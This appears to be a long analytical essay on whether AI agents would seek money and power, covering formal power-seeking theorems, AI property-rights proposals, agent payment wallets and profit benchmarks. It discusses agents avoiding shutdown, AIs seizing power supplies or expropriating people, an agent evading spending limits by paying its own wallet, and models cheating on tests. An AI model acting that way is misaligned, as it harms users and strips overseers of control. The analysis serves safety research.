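When Ana and Ben both want the last loaf, they bid for it, and the loser goes home with water. The models so far don't include the option of taking the loaf without paying. An agent that can take what it wants may have much less use for money.

### A model that contains resources

Turner and colleagues only conjectured that farsighted agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. Benson-Tilsen and Soares had already modeled resources explicitly in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016). Their model's universe consists of separate regions, each with its own state. At every step, the agent commits resources to the regions and takes one action in each. The resources it commits to a region determine which actions it can take there. One function then gives the region's next state, and another gives the resources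 the agent gets back. The agent keeps any resources it does not commit, and it can always halt, which requires none.

A plan lists an action and an allocation of resources for each step. It is feasible if the agent has what each step requires. The agent assigns a utility to the final state of each region, adds these up and follows a feasible plan with the highest total. The model has no discount rate and does not average over goals. Its theorems hold for any single agent that meets their conditions. Thorstad's objection that relabelled goals tell us little about an agent's actual goal therefore does not apply to them.

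The theorems concern regions to which the agent is indifferent, meaning that their final state doesn't affect its utility. An action is null if it brings back nothing new from the region. A "cheap lunch" is a plan for one region in which every action returns at least the resources the agent committed, and at least one returns more. Theorem 2 applies when a cheap lunch in such a region uses only resources that the agent doesn't need elsewhere, and the proceeds let the agent achieve a better result in the other regions than it could without them. Every optimal plan then includes a non-null action in that region.

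Suppose an agent wants only to have its house painted red, and has a cart but no paint. A nearby village has plenty of paint, and the agent doesn't care what happens there. Any plan that brings nothing back from the village leaves the house unpainted. Sending the cart to fetch paint gets the agent a red house without sacrificing anything it cares about, so every optimal plan fetches something from the village.

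Theorem 3 extends this to agents that care a little about the village. If the red house is worth 1 and the condition of the village can change the agent's utility by at most 0.3, the agent still fetches the paint. A dislike of stealing, which Gallow's model allows for, would count here only if the theft changed the final state.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with the Bit Universe, where each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn any bit, which destroys it and yields a unit of energy, and it can use a unit to flip another bit. It wants 1s in the regions it cares about. Suppose region A reads 000, region B reads 101, and the agent cares only about A. It burns all of B and uses the energy to turn A into 111. If it instead values a 1 in B twice as much as a 1 in A, it burns two bits of A to turn B into 111 and the last bit of A into a 1. It changes B in both cases, which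 would matter to anyone who lived there and had other preferences.

Hall and Waser argued that trade and cooperation are useful for most goals. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that an agent will trade only while trade yields more than it could get by force or other means. They think trade is likely to be the easiest way to get resources from people only if the machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. Tipler had argued that resources are so abundant elsewhere that powerful agents would ignore the Earth. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer that an agent can use both those resources and the Earth's, unless stripping the Earth takes more resources than it yields. *New paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares was executive director, includes the same proviso.

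The prediction about trade follows from the assumption that the agent picks the best available plan, and it isn't one of the numbered theorems. The theorems don't distinguish trade from robbery. A non-null action is any action that brings back something new, so the agent with the unpainted house could satisfy Theorem 2 by doing a day's work for the paint.

### Can a coin be one of the resources?

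The definition doesn't rule out treating money as a resource. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that resources need not be physical, and they show how to represent technology as a resource that makes further actions available. A coin can work the same way. If the agent commits a coin to the baker's region, it can buy bread there, and it gets back a loaf instead of the coin. Buying bread is not a cheap lunch, because the coin doesn't return, but earning a coin can be. Theorem 2 can therefore imply that the agent will get coins if it needs them for something it wants in another region.

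The difficulty is that regions in this model affect each other only through the agent's resources. Suppose an agent has coins that circulate in an eastern and a western village. It strips the eastern village of everything useful, then tries to spend the coins in the western one. A real baker in the west would hesitate to take them, because she used to accept them partly to spend in the east. In the model, whether she accepts them depends only on the state of her own region and on what the agent commits there, so the coins keep their full value even though half the people who gave them value are gone.

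A modeller can avoid this by putting both villages in one region, whose state records whether people still accept coins. But robbing the region and trading with it are then both non-null plans for that region, and the theorems don't establish which is better. Alternatively, the modeller could treat the agent's reputation as a resource. An agent can lose only the resources it has committed, so robbery would have to commit its reputation. Robbery would no longer be a cheap lunch if the agent then lost that reputation.

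Matter and energy fit the formal results more easily than money does. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite an estimate that a square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day, which an agent with solar panels can use no matter who else survives. They acknowledge that their model handles other agents only if the agent has a general way to predict the results of its actions, and they leave competition between similarly powerful agents to future work.

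### What the agent loses by taking

The following example is this reference's own. An agent buys supplies from a merchant in every period at a price of p, and each purchase leaves it better off by g than it would be without the trade. One day it could take the supplies instead. That would save p once and cost c, which covers the effort, the risk of injury and any penalty. It would also end all trade from the next period on. With discount rate γ, the lost trade is worth γg + γ²g + …, which adds up to γg/(1 − γ). The agent therefore pays if

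p ≤ c + γg/(1 − γ)

Suppose p is 10, c is 2 and g is 1. Taking yields 8 immediately, so the agent pays only if future trade is worth at least 8, which requires γ to be at least 8/9. If g is 0, there is no future trade to lose, and the agent takes the supplies however patient it is.

| Case | The agent pays if γ is at least |
|---|---|
| p = 10, c = 2, g = 1 | 0.89 |
| Taking costs nothing (c = 0) | 0.91 |
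| Taking costs as much as paying (c = 10) | any value |
| The merchants identify the thief only half the time | 0.94 |
| Only one of ten equally useful merchants stops trading | 0.99 |
| The agent can take a whole warehouse (p = 100) | 0.99 |
| The agent no longer needs the merchants (g = 0) | no value |

A patient agent may pay even when it could steal at no cost, because a merchant who has lost her stock won't bring more tomorrow. This assumes she is free to stop. If the agent could force her to keep supplying it, theft wouldn't end the supply, and the agent would pay only if p were no more than c. The agent's choice also depends on whether other merchants hear of the theft and care about it. If nine out of ten keep trading with the thief, its remaining coins are nearly as useful as before.

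An agent that loses the restraint also loses its use for money. If it can make everything it wants, it has no reason to buy, so it loses nothing if merchants refuse its coins. If it can easily take everything, it doesn't need coins either. In the original shop, a customer able to carry off any of nine goods has a POWER of 0.9 at every balance, including zero. Such an agent can seek POWER without seeking money, and each coin adds less as the agent gets better at taking things.

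### Giving AI systems something to lose

One proposal is to give AI systems a reason to keep trading. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) consider systems that can do a wide range of human jobs and pursue long-term goals people don't share. Under present law, the company that made such a system owns it. The company has good reason to delete or retrain the system, which gives the system good reason to prevent this, if necessary by disempowering the people who would help the company.

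In the model, humans and AIs each choose whether to attack or ignore each other. If both ignore, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Attacking is better whatever the other side does, so both attack. Threats of punishment don't change this, because the AI already expects to be deleted. A contract not to attack wouldn't be credible, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it.

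Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as companies can. The property has to include currency, since an AI gains nothing from a bargain if anyone may confiscate the proceeds. With these rights, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, then make more small bargains of a size that courts can enforce. In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking.

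This count leaves out discounting, which Salib and Goldstein say would in general only mean that more trades were needed. That is true only of very patient agents. An endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − γ), which reaches 5,000 only if the discount factor γ is at least 0.9994. With γ at 0.999, the series is never worth more than 3,000, however long it lasts. Agents that trade more often can meet the condition with less patience. An agent that trades daily has to value a gain one year away at at least 80% of the same gain today, while one that trades weekly has to value it at at least 97%. The payoffs are only illustrative, but any other numbers would also require some minimum level of patience.

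Their game also sets an attacker's total payoff at 5,000 no matter how much it has already earned. An actual AI system might trade for years, attack, and keep the computers it had bought. Its past gains would then give it no reason not to attack. Only the prospect of future trade could give it one, as in the merchant example.

Even when trade is worth more than attacking, peace depends on what each side expects the other to do. Salib and Goldstein point out that mutual attack remains an equilibrium, much as everyone refusing coins does. If continued trade is worth 6,000 to each side, a side should cooperate only if it thinks there is at least an even chance that the other will too. If trade is worth 10,000, a one-in-six chance is enough. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting AI systems rights before the systems become dangerous, so that they have less reason to fear an attack.

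The argument requires people to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the principle that it can make sense to hire someone who is worse at a job than you are. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees. She does better to pay an accountant $300, even though the accountant takes an hour. Similarly, an AI whose goal is to find prime numbers and which is short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers, because doing the work itself would take up chips it could use to find primes.

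This works only if people don't use up whatever the AI is short of. People can live without advanced chips but not without energy. Salib and Goldstein accept that if energy is the bottleneck, the AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and leave people to starve. Trade in land or minerals can't replace trade in labour for long, because it ends once the AI has bought what it wants.

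They cite evidence that trade promotes peace. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. But in both cases people were living alongside other people, and neither side could expect to take everything easily and never need the other again.

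A common worry is that an AI with property could buy weapons or better hardware until attacking became easy. Salib and Goldstein reply that for a moderately powerful AI, conflict is practically certain without rights, so rights can at worst delay it, although the delay might make it more destructive. This reply depends on how they model the original situation, and they allow that it could be modeled as a different game. If peace were possible without rights, the danger of enriching an AI would weigh more heavily against granting rights.

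They would also attach duties to the rights, such as a ban on self-improvement without human oversight. An AI with savings has something to lose, so fines could deter it. They suggest a system that would cripple advanced chip production if an AI tried to take over. In the merchant example, fines and sabotage both raise c, so they could restrain an agent even when g is low, if the agent can't disable them first.

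*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) addresses the related worry that rights would make it illegal to shut down a dangerous system. It argues that the law can reconcile rights with shutdown, as it does when human rights conflict, and that a system may be less inclined to cooperate with people who can delete it at will. The off-switch would count towards c, as long as it worked.

### Property when nobody needs the owner's labour

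Guive Assadi defends property rights for AI systems without assuming that people will have any work to sell. On episode 48 of AXRP (2026), he said that people could be pure rentiers, living on income from what they own, and that AIs would still respect their property because expropriating people might disrupt the capital markets that the AIs themselves use. Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* adds that every functioning complex economy depends on secure property. An AI covered by the same law as people would have to wonder whether seizures of human property would later extend to its own.

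This changes what g measures. AIs might gain a great deal from trading with one another even if no human ever sold them anything, so an AI could need money long after it stopped needing people. *Against Coercion* (2026) relies on a similar idea. It proposes that AIs should own their computing resources and their weights, the learned numbers that determine how a system behaves. One objection is that a superintelligence might keep such an agreement only at first. The paper answers that AIs would also want protection from each other.

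AIs might be able to take people's property without endangering their own, which is a problem for Assadi's argument. When governments froze Russia's reserves, sellers elsewhere kept accepting euros because most holders didn't expect to be next. A rule that protected AI owners but not human ones would be easy to state, and if AIs trusted one another to keep to it, taking human property would not end any trade they valued. The argument is stronger if AIs differ widely in power, since the weaker ones would have reason to fear that the rule would change. It is also stronger if people and AIs own things jointly, because seizing one group's shares in a company would damage the other group.

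People could also lose their property while the law still recognised property rights. A land tax based on the most profitable use of a site could price a family out of a flat with room for several hundred server racks. *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain*, a LessWrong discussion, contrasts the violent seizures of the French Revolution with an imagined kingdom where some nobles make the laws so complex that they can dispossess the others by due process. It notes that kings had to care about nobles, and nobles about peasants, partly because of what those below them produced.

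The same reasoning applies to people and governments that own AI systems. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* predicts that once artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do human work, capital will become more important relative to labour and those who already hold power will become more entrenched. This contradicts the common claim that money won't matter after AGI. An owner who once had to hire thousands of people could buy chips and electricity instead, and would have less reason to care what happened to those people. Capital here includes factories and data centres as well as money, and a data centre, unlike a bank balance, can serve its owner directly.

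Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* discusses citizens who live on a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. A common worry is that this arrangement would be fragile, because the state would have to keep supporting people whose labour had become worth little to it. In the merchant example, g has fallen and the government still has to pay p. Epoch AI considers giving citizens "tangible control over capital", which at its limit would include the ability to shut down or destroy it, though it warns of immense risks if this is done badly. Shares in a data centre protect their holder only if courts and officials enforce them, whereas a switch that cuts the power gives its holder some bargaining power even if they refuse, as long as the switch works and nobody takes it away.

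## AI agents today: who controls their money and what they do with it

An AI agent here is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by sending emails or placing orders. People who let an agent shop for them today can control it by withdrawing its permission to spend their money. This is easier than controlling a very capable AI, though someone who could cut the power to its data centre would have some hold over it.

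### Who owns the money

Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids governmental entities from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI. The same ban also covers plants, bodies of water and the weather. In Tennessee, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy, a law of April 2026 clarifies that a "person" in the state's code does not include AI, software, computer hardware or any type of machine.

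*Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts twelve states where legislators have introduced bills since 2022 to ban legal personhood for AI, declare AI non-conscious or do something related. Four had passed, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. Oklahoma's House of Representatives approved a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Both articles call the laws premature, though *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* accepts that legal personhood could have drawbacks as well as benefits.

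Ohio's H.B. 469, as introduced, would prohibit AI systems from owning property, bearing liability or holding a leadership position in a business (Strohacker 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). This is close to the opposite of Salib and Goldstein's proposal to let AI systems own property and make contracts.

These laws don't physically prevent a program from controlling a bitcoin key, but they affect what happens when somebody takes the coins. A program that the law doesn't recognise as a person probably couldn't sue to get them back, but the person or company that runs it might. The agent's claim to its balance therefore depends on a human owner, who may want to spend the money on something else.

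### Who can stop a payment

Online payment systems are usually designed for a person who presses the "buy" button. Google created AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol, so that others can verify that a user authorized an agent to make a particular purchase. It relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user agreed to. If the user is present, the agent records one mandate when the user asks for an item and another when they approve the final basket, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. More than 60 firms, including Mastercard and PayPal, supported the launch.

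If the agent buys the wrong thing, the card network can compare the disputed order with the mandate the user signed, according to AP2's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The same page describes purchases fully delegated to agents as coming in the near future. An agent that pays by card in this way has permission to draw on the user's balance but has no balance of its own.

Crypto wallets give agents more independence. With Circle's *Agent Wallets*, an agent can hold USDC and pay for services without asking the user each time. Circle splits control of the wallet's key into two shares, both needed to sign a payment, and the agent never sees either. The user can set daily or monthly limits and list the addresses the agent may or may not pay. Circle cannot move the money without the user's authorisation, but it screens every transfer and blocks any that involve sanctioned parties. Circle also issues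 USDC and can freeze tokens at an address, as it did in the Tornado Cash case.

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, offers a similar product. Agents using it can spend, earn and trade without human approval for each transaction, within limits on each session and payment, according to The Paypers' *Coinbase launches Agentic Wallets for autonomous AI agents*. ForkLog reports that the private keys stay inside Coinbase's infrastructure and never reach the language model. So although The Paypers describes the wallets as non-custodial, an agent can't copy its key and move to another provider.

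| How the agent pays | Who can stop it from paying | Who can reverse a completed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Card, with an AP2 mandate | The user, the bank that issued the card and the card network | The card network, after a dispute |
| USDC in a Circle agent wallet | The user and Circle | The recipient, by sending it back |
| Tokens in a Coinbase agent wallet | The user, Coinbase and, for some tokens, the issuer | The recipient, by sending them back |
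| Bitcoin, with a key that the agent holds | Whoever can switch off the agent | The recipient, by sending it back |

A spending limit doesn't necessarily restrict whom an agent pays. Unless the user also restricts the recipient addresses, the agent could send small sums to a wallet whose key it holds, where the user's limits would not apply.

In the shop model, an agent that has eight coins but whose user lets it spend only two has a POWER of 0.75, compared with 0.90 if it could spend all eight. A ninth coin would not change its POWER, but permission to spend a third coin would raise it to 0.80. If such an agent wanted more power, gaining its user's trust or getting around the limit would help it more than earning money. Whether it would try any of these depends on its training.

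### Power-seeking without optimality

Turner and colleagues' original theorems assume that the agent always finds the best plan for its goal. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replace this assumption with a much weaker one. They consider any procedure that takes some parameter θ, such as a reward function, and produces a decision. Let p(A | θ) be the probability that the agent brings about an outcome in set A, and p(B | θ) the same for set B. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if some relabelling φ reverses every decision that favours A:

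if p(A | θ) > p(B | θ), then p(A | φθ) < p(B | φθ)

The procedure is retargetable n times over if, for each set of relabelled versions of a parameter, there are n relabellings that each turn every parameter favouring A into one favouring B. The modeller must allow all the resulting parameters, and no two of them can be the same. Each parameter that favours A then has n partners of its own that favour B, so among the relabelled versions of any parameter, at least n times as many favour B as favour A.

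Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Pac-Man. He can let a ghost kill him at once, or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. If dying has a utility of 10 and the fruits have 5 and 0, an agent that maximises utility chooses to die. If the utility of dying is swapped with that of either fruit, the agent chooses to survive. Twice as many ways of assigning the three utilities to the outcomes therefore favour survival as favour dying. The same holds for any three different utilities.

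The agent does not have to maximise anything. One that picks an outcome at random survives two times in three, whatever its utilities. One that always picks the outcome with the lowest utility also survives in two thirds of the relabellings. An agent that always runs into the ghost is not retargetable, because changing the parameter never affects what it does.

In the shop, the majority still depends on how many new goods the agent can buy by earning money. If an agent has one coin, can earn seven more, and picks among the nine goods at random, it has to earn money first seven times in nine, but this doesn't show that it wants money. Dropping the assumption that agents act optimally makes the result more realistic but no more favourable to money.

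An algorithm's retargetability also depends on its ability. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game in which players collect treasure from a series of rooms. DQN, an early algorithm that combined reinforcement learning with a neural network, explores too poorly to leave the first room under any of the item rewards they consider, so relabelling those rewards can't send it to another room. An algorithm that can find both the key in the first room and a sword further on will fetch whichever has the higher reward, so swapping the rewards redirects it.

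Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be easier to retarget, so sufficiently advanced training will produce systems that seek power under most reward settings. They list exceptions, including systems whose goals match human interests and systems that people can retarget toward different immediate actions but not different final outcomes.

For an agent that follows instructions, the user's request can serve as θ. If users asked for each of the nine goods equally often, an obedient and capable agent would have to earn money for seven requests in nine. But most users may want water or bread. Turner later acknowledged that it is unrealistic to assume that people who might specify one utility function might also specify any relabelling of it. Thorstad's objection about relabelled goals is similar.

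### Goals that fit the training

Training rules out relabelled goals that would have led to different behaviour. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) ask whether power-seeking is still likely among the remaining goals, which they call the training-compatible goal set. This set contains every reward function for which the trained agent's actions during training were the best available.

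Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin at the end of each level. Wanting the coin and wanting to reach the end of the level both fit this training. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. (The coin is only an object in the game, and the agent can't buy anything with it.)

Krakovna and Kramar then place a trained agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or do something else. Shutdown gives its reward only once, but the agent can visit some other states repeatedly. If a goal makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the rewards for shutdown and one of those repeatable states produces a new goal. Under the new goal, the agent prefers to stay on if it is patient enough for its discounted visits to that state to add up to more than one. None of these states appeared in training, so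 the new goal fits the training just as well as the old one.

With n such states, the agent avoids shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the goals for which the choice matters. For nine states, this is 90%. The proof requires a finite environment, non-negative rewards and an agent that has learned a goal, with every goal compatible with its training equally likely. The agent must also be unable to return from the new situation to any state it visited in training. Krakovna and Kramar present these conditions as simplifications and call for research on how likely they are to hold.

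The ban on negative rewards matters because an agent that receives a negative reward in every state may prefer the one-time penalty of shutdown to a penalty that continues forever. More broadly, Tarsney notes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that results with substantial assumptions about goals or environments give only limited support to a thesis as general as Bostrom's.

The fraction n/(n + 1) applies to money only if the agent has none, because only then does declining to earn leave a single outcome, as shutdown does. The agent may also have already made choices with money in training. Suppose bread and water cost one coin each and cake costs two. If the agent had one coin in training and bought bread instead of water, the goals that fit this choice rank bread above water but can rank cake anywhere. If the rewards are independent and uniform, cake is best under a third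 of these goals, the same as before training. If the agent had two coins and still bought bread, cake is not the unique favourite under any goal that fits, so the agent does not need a second coin.

This example breaks Krakovna and Kramar's last condition, because the agent can reach the bread and water both during and after training. Most real uses of money would break it too, because language models learn from text full of prices, wages and purchases, and developers can train them on shopping tasks. A choice about money is less likely to be wholly new to them than a choice about their own shutdown.

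### What reward teaches

In Krakovna and Kramar's work, the goal an agent learns can differ from the reward it was trained on. Turner warns against conflating the two in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argues that deep reinforcement learning will not produce agents that primarily value their reward signal, and that a reward function does not express how good outcomes are. Reward strengthens whatever processes inside the system led to it. A robot rewarded for picking up trash gets better at recognising trash and more inclined to pick it up.

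A developer could train a shopkeeping agent with a reward equal to its profit. On Turner's account, this training might strengthen habits such as comparing suppliers and reordering popular drinks. The agent could become very good at making money without wanting it, and might not seek it when it had no shop to run. But the training could also teach it to seek money in many settings, and we can't tell from the reward function alone which would happen.

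Turner and Tadepalli include a similar warning in a footnote. They also speculate that highly capable trained agents may pursue internal goals, and that training with different rewards would give them different goals. If so, developers could still retarget them by changing the reward. Turner has since written that his first paper strongly encourages readers to mistake reward for the agent's goal, and that the second does so less.

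He also now thinks reward-seeking agents are more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models have read about reward before anyone trains them with it. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce them spontaneously. He thinks a model that cheats on a programming test has usually found an unintended way to do the task and isn't trying to raise its reward signal. An agent that exploits a bug to inflate its bank balance in a simulated business might also have just found an unintended way to do its task.

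Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often combine what people ultimately want with what they believe will help them get it. For example, a charity might want to feed people but reward its agent for raising funds. If the agent learned to value the funds themselves, it might be reluctant to spend them on food. It would then be seeking money as a final goal, so its behaviour would not support the claim that agents with other goals converge on seeking money.

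### Tests where profit is the goal

Several benchmarks measure how well agents make money. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Backlund and Petersson, a language model runs a simulated vending machine over a long period. It orders products by email, and a second agent does the physical work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet managed the business well in its best run. In its shortest run, it failed to stock the machine, searched the web for emergency contacts and wrote to an imaginary executive team about the business's imminent collapse.

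The model then announced that the business had closed. When the simulation kept charging fees, the model sent an emergency message complaining that they were unauthorised. It had lost track of its situation, so we can learn little from the run about how much it cared about money. The model is also old now, and we can't judge from its failures what current systems can do.

*AutoVend* (2026) extends the task to a network of vending machines. Agents have to decide what to buy and when to send it out. Stock in the shared warehouse earns nothing until it reaches a machine, but each restocking visit costs money. Four of the five language-model agents did worse than a baseline that manages stock by fixed rules.

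Profit is weak evidence of motive. The baseline, a rule for restocking shelves, has no desire to be rich, yet it outperformed most of the agents. An agent that liked holding money might also do badly, because a vending business has to spend before it can sell anything.

The assigned goal in these benchmarks is profit, so success shows that an agent can pursue money when asked to. It can't show that agents with other goals converge on money. The benchmarks are still relevant to a precondition of the formal results, which is that the agent can be retargeted. An agent that can't run a business can't be retargeted to goals that require the income from one, just as an algorithm that can't leave the first room can't be retargeted to goals outside it. An agent that scored well enough would not have this limitation.

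### Tests where money could be a means

InstrumentalEval comes closer to the question. It contains 76 tasks in six groups, based on the classic list of instrumental goals. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) applies it to successive saved versions of OLMo-3, an open language model. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check, such as whether a sum is correct, determines the reward. Comparing versions before and after this training can help separate its effects from what the model had already learned from text.

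A second language model judges each response, scoring it from 0 to 1 for instrumentally convergent behaviour. The Instrumental Rate is the share of responses that pass a threshold of 0.5. The researchers also measure how often two judges agree. They treat instrumental convergence as the thesis that ability and goal-directedness make such behaviour useful only under some conditions.

With 76 tasks, the rate can be quite imprecise. If 15 responses pass, the rate is about 20%, give or take roughly nine percentage points if the tasks are a random sample of possible ones. Two judges can also agree and both be wrong. More fundamentally, a model can describe a plan to acquire resources without being inclined to carry it out. A high overall rate would also be weak evidence about money in particular, because the six groups cover several instrumental goals.

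Researchers can also measure an agent's influence without a judge to interpret its answers. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) measures empowerment as the information that an agent's actions carry about later states, averaged over the states the agent visits. If rewards are uniformly distributed, higher empowerment should mean higher expected reward. This resembles the reasoning behind POWER, but empowerment here describes the agent's real behaviour instead of an ideal agent's.

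In the shop, an agent with no coins can only take the water, so its choice carries no information. If it has one coin and picks water or bread with equal probability, its choice carries one bit. If it has eight coins and picks evenly among nine goods, its choice carries about 3.2 bits. An agent with eight coins that always picks water still has a POWER of 0.90, but its choice carries zero bits.

Estimates of this kind could show whether a larger balance gives an agent more influence, by comparing similar situations with different amounts of money. They would not show whether the agent tries to increase its balance, since an agent that inherited a fortune could become more influential without having sought the money.

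### An experiment that could settle more

An agent that started mining cryptocurrency during an unrelated task would seem to provide stronger evidence than any of these tests. But it might have needed the coins to finish the task, or it might have copied something common in its training data. A single case also couldn't show how many other goals would lead to the same behaviour.

A direct test would give the same agent many different goals and let it earn coins without telling it to. In the shop with nine goods, the agent starts with one coin and can do small jobs to earn up to seven more. In each run, the experimenter asks for one good and doesn't mention the jobs. Only two of the goods are affordable without earning more coins. In another set of runs, the shopkeeper announces beforehand that the shop no longer accepts coins.

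| Kind of agent | Goods that need more coins | Goods it can already afford | Expensive goods, but the shop refuses coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats money as a means | Earns | Doesn't earn | Doesn't earn |
| Values coins, or earns out of habit | Earns | Earns | Earns |
| Can't earn, or waits for instructions | Doesn't earn | Doesn't earn | Doesn't earn |

The experimenter should also record how much the agent earns. An agent that needs three coins and stops there is different from one that keeps working until it has all eight, unless the second agent has reason to expect prices to rise. Other runs could forbid paid work or limit spending. Earning money when a task requires it is often just competence, and people who worry about power-seeking are concerned that an agent will keep earning against its user's wishes.

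The result would still depend on the list of goals. A capable agent will nearly always earn money if the experimenter asks only for expensive goods, but never needs to if the experimenter asks only for water. To estimate how often real agents would seek money, researchers would have to draw the goals from what users actually ask for and use real prices.
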